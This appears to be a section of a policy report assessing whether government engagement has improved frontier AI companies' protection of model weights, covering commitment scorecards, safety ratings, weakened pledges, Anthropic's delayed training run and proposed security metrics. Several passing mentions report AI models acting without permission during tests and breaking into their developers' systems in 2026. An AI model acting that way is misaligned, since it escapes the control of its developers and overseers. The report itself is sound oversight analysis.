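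Some of the evidence about ordinary security does apply to AI companies. Foreign intelligence services can use sophisticated methods, but they don't need to if a company leaves an old key active or keeps passwords in a spreadsheet. Microsoft and the British banks had plenty of money and still made basic mistakes. A frontier developer should therefore not assume that it can do without the protections in Cyber Essentials, even though it needs many more.

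The experience with certificates matters especially for AI developers that plan to protect model weights with tamper-resistant hardware. If the developer picks the laboratory that certifies the device, the laboratory may test the device leniently, as the payment-card scanners did with online shops. A regulator could choose the laboratory instead, or occasionally submit a device with a deliberate flaw to see whether the laboratory finds it. Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning services in a similar way for less than $1,200.

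A decade was too long to leave guidance for chemical plants unreviewed, and guidance for AI developers would go out of date much sooner. The law should therefore set a schedule for reviewing technical requirements and fund the staff to do it. It should also avoid an expiry date that could suddenly leave inspectors without authority.

The power grid is a less encouraging precedent for voluntary rules in AI. Utilities had a direct reason to want their neighbours to be secure, yet it still took a law to make all of them follow the rules. An AI developer suffers less from a theft at a competitor than a utility does from an attack on its neighbour, and may even benefit if the competitor's customers switch. It therefore has less self-interest in asking for binding rules, although a theft with terrible consequences could hurt the whole industry.

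## Whether it has improved security at AI companies

Leading AI companies describe more security measures today than they did in 2023, and some are demanding. It is much less certain that models are now harder to steal, or that governments brought about the change. Researchers have compared what companies disclose, but no public record tracks the defences themselves from year to year.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

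The most careful comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the 16 companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used phrases from the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised, so leaks and press reports did not count.

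The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. It had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17 per cent. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower one. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The highest score was two points out of three, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned an insider-risk programme.

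A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. The companies had not promised to publish how they protected their weights, and they had security reasons to say little. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed as much without helping thieves. The commitment also made little sense for some signatories, because several mostly did not develop their own models and Meta was giving away the weights of its main model.

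The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the first group's earlier start is a weak explanation for the gap. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

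Government involvement visibly affected one indicator, whether companies share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they did, and both received credit for it through their 2024 testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

### Independent ratings

Newer ratings cover more of companies' safety practices but little of their security. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, rates nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts awarded the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

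None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The closest ones cover rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, monitoring of models inside the company, and reporting of serious incidents. A company could therefore have poor defences against theft and still get a respectable grade.

Between the winter 2025 edition and the next one, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+. Some of this change may be unrelated to security, because the institute also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use of AI.

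SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, asks more pointed questions about security: whether a company has precisely defined its "containment measures" (mostly protections against theft), whether it has shown that they are sufficient, and whether outsiders verify them. In its July 2025 ratings, which cover risk management as a whole, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

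These ratings all depend heavily on what companies write. Even a frank document rarely shows how often managers grant exceptions to a rule or whether engineers find ways around it. Raters may score a company that keeps its strong defences secret below one that writes well about weak defences.

Disclosure laws make progress harder to measure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study now, the scores would probably rise even if no company had improved its security.

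A good grade is weak evidence of good security. Anthropic had the highest grade in July, but at the end of August it attributed the summer's incidents, in which its models had acted without permission during tests, partly to "a failure of operational security" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### What the companies have promised

Companies' own commitments give a longer record, and they show movement in both directions.

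| Company | Main security commitment | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, applied since May 2025 | Leaves out sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research | The levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on other developers |
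| OpenAI | Strict controls, with outside audits, for models it rates "high" in capability | Can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| Meta | Restricted access and protection against theft for models above its risk thresholds | For the most dangerous models, only as far as is "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | Protection against theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | No equivalent promise about foreign states |

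The commitments in the table date from 2025, and companies have revised some of the documents since.

Anthropic has described its measures in the most detail. It first applied these measures, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company listed more than 100 controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and equipment limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The last is an early version of the traffic cap discussed above. Also in May, just before it applied the standard, Anthropic loosened its policy by narrowing its promise about insiders.

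In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it weakened an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited RAND's view that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. If this was a real reason for the change, the lack of government help contributed to the weaker promise. Anthropic has since issued four revisions with the changes marked, the latest in force from July.

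The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some cited what their competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

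A pledge to pause matters for security because it can make protection a condition of training. If a company has promised not to train a model until its defences could keep out a criminal gang, training has to wait until those defences are ready. Once the company drops the promise, training can go ahead even if the security team misses its deadline.

The same companies published more detailed frameworks as they retreated. The institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached. They complained that the new versions sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a project. At OpenAI, for instance, executives can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI for deciding whether to release a model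 that crossed a danger threshold.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic made its most costly known security decision in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main aims were to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

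Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. He could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Not all of that work would make models harder to steal, because improving a model's alignment does not make it harder to copy.

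There is no public evidence that any government asked for the delay. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported no official role.

Officials may still have had some influence. Anthropic had been telling the NSA and CAISI about its models' cryptographic discoveries since the summer, and fear of Chinese theft reportedly shaped the NSA's response. Those talks could have made executives more worried about their defences. But the company was also under pressure from elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic had also just gone public, and its share price rose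 on news of the delay, so the decision may have cost it less than a six-week delay would suggest.

The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes put security ahead of speed without being ordered to, but not that others will. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, someone outside the company would have to confirm the improvement. Anthropic could make its own decision in January more convincing by publishing the security standard it set for itself and letting an outside tester say whether the company had met it.

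### How much credit governments deserve

The clearest government contribution is that CAISI and UK AISI found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, although fixing those flaws did little to protect the companies' model weights.

Governments also seem to have got companies to put their safety policies in writing. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new, revised or draft frameworks that month, very likely at least partly because of the deadline. Companies also expanded their frameworks before the American and European deadlines, which fits the same pattern.

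Other improvements have more obvious causes. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 because its own policy called for it once the company could no longer rule out that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved sensitive technology onto isolated computers, added fingerprint checks at some doors and begun blocking internet connections that staff had not approved. The newspaper said this effort sped up after OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its models' break-ins because OpenAI had just disclosed one.

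Even in these cases, companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation. Anthropic applied ASL-3 two months before the EU published its code of practice, but developers had been commenting on drafts of the code for months. A company that expected the requirement might have brought its plans forward, though only its executives would know whether it did.

Comparing companies that accepted a rule with companies that refused it could help, but so far signing the European code has been a poor guide to how a company scores in the *AI Safety Index*. Mistral signed the whole code and came last. xAI signed the security chapter and fell to an F, while Meta rejected the code and moved up. These results don't show that the code made companies worse, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and the index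 does not measure weight security.

Some government help may never become public. If the NSA warned a developer about a spy on its staff, neither would be likely to announce it, so public evidence probably understates what intelligence sharing achieves. Warnings that came too late or that nobody could use may also have stayed secret, and outsiders have no good way to correct for these missing successes and failures.

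### Why a count of thefts cannot settle it

A few years without a known model theft are only modest evidence of success, as the example of ten developers showed. A similar calculation shows how much confidence such a record can justify.

If six companies each had a 10 per cent risk of a serious theft every year, the chance of three years without such a theft at any of them would be about 15 per cent. If government engagement halved each company's risk, that chance would rise to about 40 per cent.

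A clean record is therefore about 2.6 times as likely with engagement that worked as with engagement that did nothing. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 73 per cent confident that engagement worked. That favours success, but a regulator would want better evidence before deciding that its rules were sufficient. All six companies would have to go more than nine years without a theft to make success 20 times as likely as failure. By then the models, the attackers and probably the companies would be quite different.

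This calculation assumes that companies notice every theft. If they notice only half, the chance of a clean public record is about 40 per cent without engagement and 63 per cent with it. The ratio falls to about 1.6, so the same person should be only about 61 per cent confident.

Better detection can make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose that companies at first notice 20 of 100 thefts. Engagement then halves the number of thefts to 50 and improves monitoring, so that companies notice 40 of them. Recorded thefts have doubled, and a minister who saw only that figure might conclude that the policy had backfired.

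The six companies' risks are also not fully independent, because the companies rent computers from some of the same cloud providers and buy chips from some of the same suppliers. A single flaw could therefore expose several of them at once, and all six may have clean records because of the same piece of luck.

### Measures that would say more

Regulators would learn more from measures that give a result every year, whether or not anyone steals a model. Three seem practical.

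| Measure | What to record | How a company could flatter it | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a test intruder | Hours from the testers' first access to an alert that staff act on | Warn the security team, or hire weak testers | How long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice their own models' real break-ins |
| Controls checked by outsiders | Share of security controls that an independent team tested in the past year | Add many trivial controls that are easy to test | Certificates from general security audits |
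| Repeat findings | Share of one review's faults that the next team finds again | Leave the old faults out of the next review's scope | Yearly summaries of attack tests on unnamed British banks |

Detection time is probably the most useful of the three because it can be compared directly with the time a thief needs to copy the weights. The company should report its slowest result as well as its average.

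The share of controls tested by outsiders shows how far a company's security claims depend on its own assurances. A high share can still leave out the few controls that prevent someone from copying the model weights. If outsiders tested 240 of a developer's 300 controls last year, the share would be 80 per cent, but those few could be among the 60 left untested. Companies should therefore report them separately.

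Repeat findings show whether a company fixes its faults. If one team of testers finds 40 faults and the next team finds 12 of the same ones a year later, 30 per cent have survived or returned. This percentage depends less on the testers' skill than the total number of findings does, since a skilled team may report more new faults even while the old ones disappear. The measure works only if someone independent decides what counts as the same fault.

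No frontier developer appears to publish any of these figures regularly. The public learned some detection times from the 2026 break-ins by companies' own models, but those break-ins were accidents, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with. OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates from general security audits, but the detailed reports usually go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. The audits mostly cover the services those customers use, so they provide little information about the security of research systems.

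Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) could also include such figures. The August edition covers the security of model weights in less than a page, in an appendix on how the company monitors its models internally. A table of detection times and repeat findings would add little length and would be of very little help to someone trying to steal the weights.

Anthropic already publishes something similar about misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists dated goals and their outcomes. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It compared its automated system with the results of programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not concern theft. But the same format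 would suit a goal such as "detect all four of next year's unannounced mock thefts within 48 hours", with an outside firm to confirm the result.

The next few months are a good time to start recording detection times. The signatories of the White House accord are due to have outside auditors by the end of December, and New York's law takes effect in January. If the auditors recorded these times straight away, later results would have a baseline.

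An agency could also test whether its own help works. Government attack teams are scarce, so some companies have to wait for them anyway. If six developers volunteered, the agency could randomly choose three for its team to help first. After six months, the same independent testers could try to break into all six, and the agency could compare how quickly each company detected them. With so few companies, only a large difference would mean much. But the agency would have these results within a year, when a count of thefts might still be zero.
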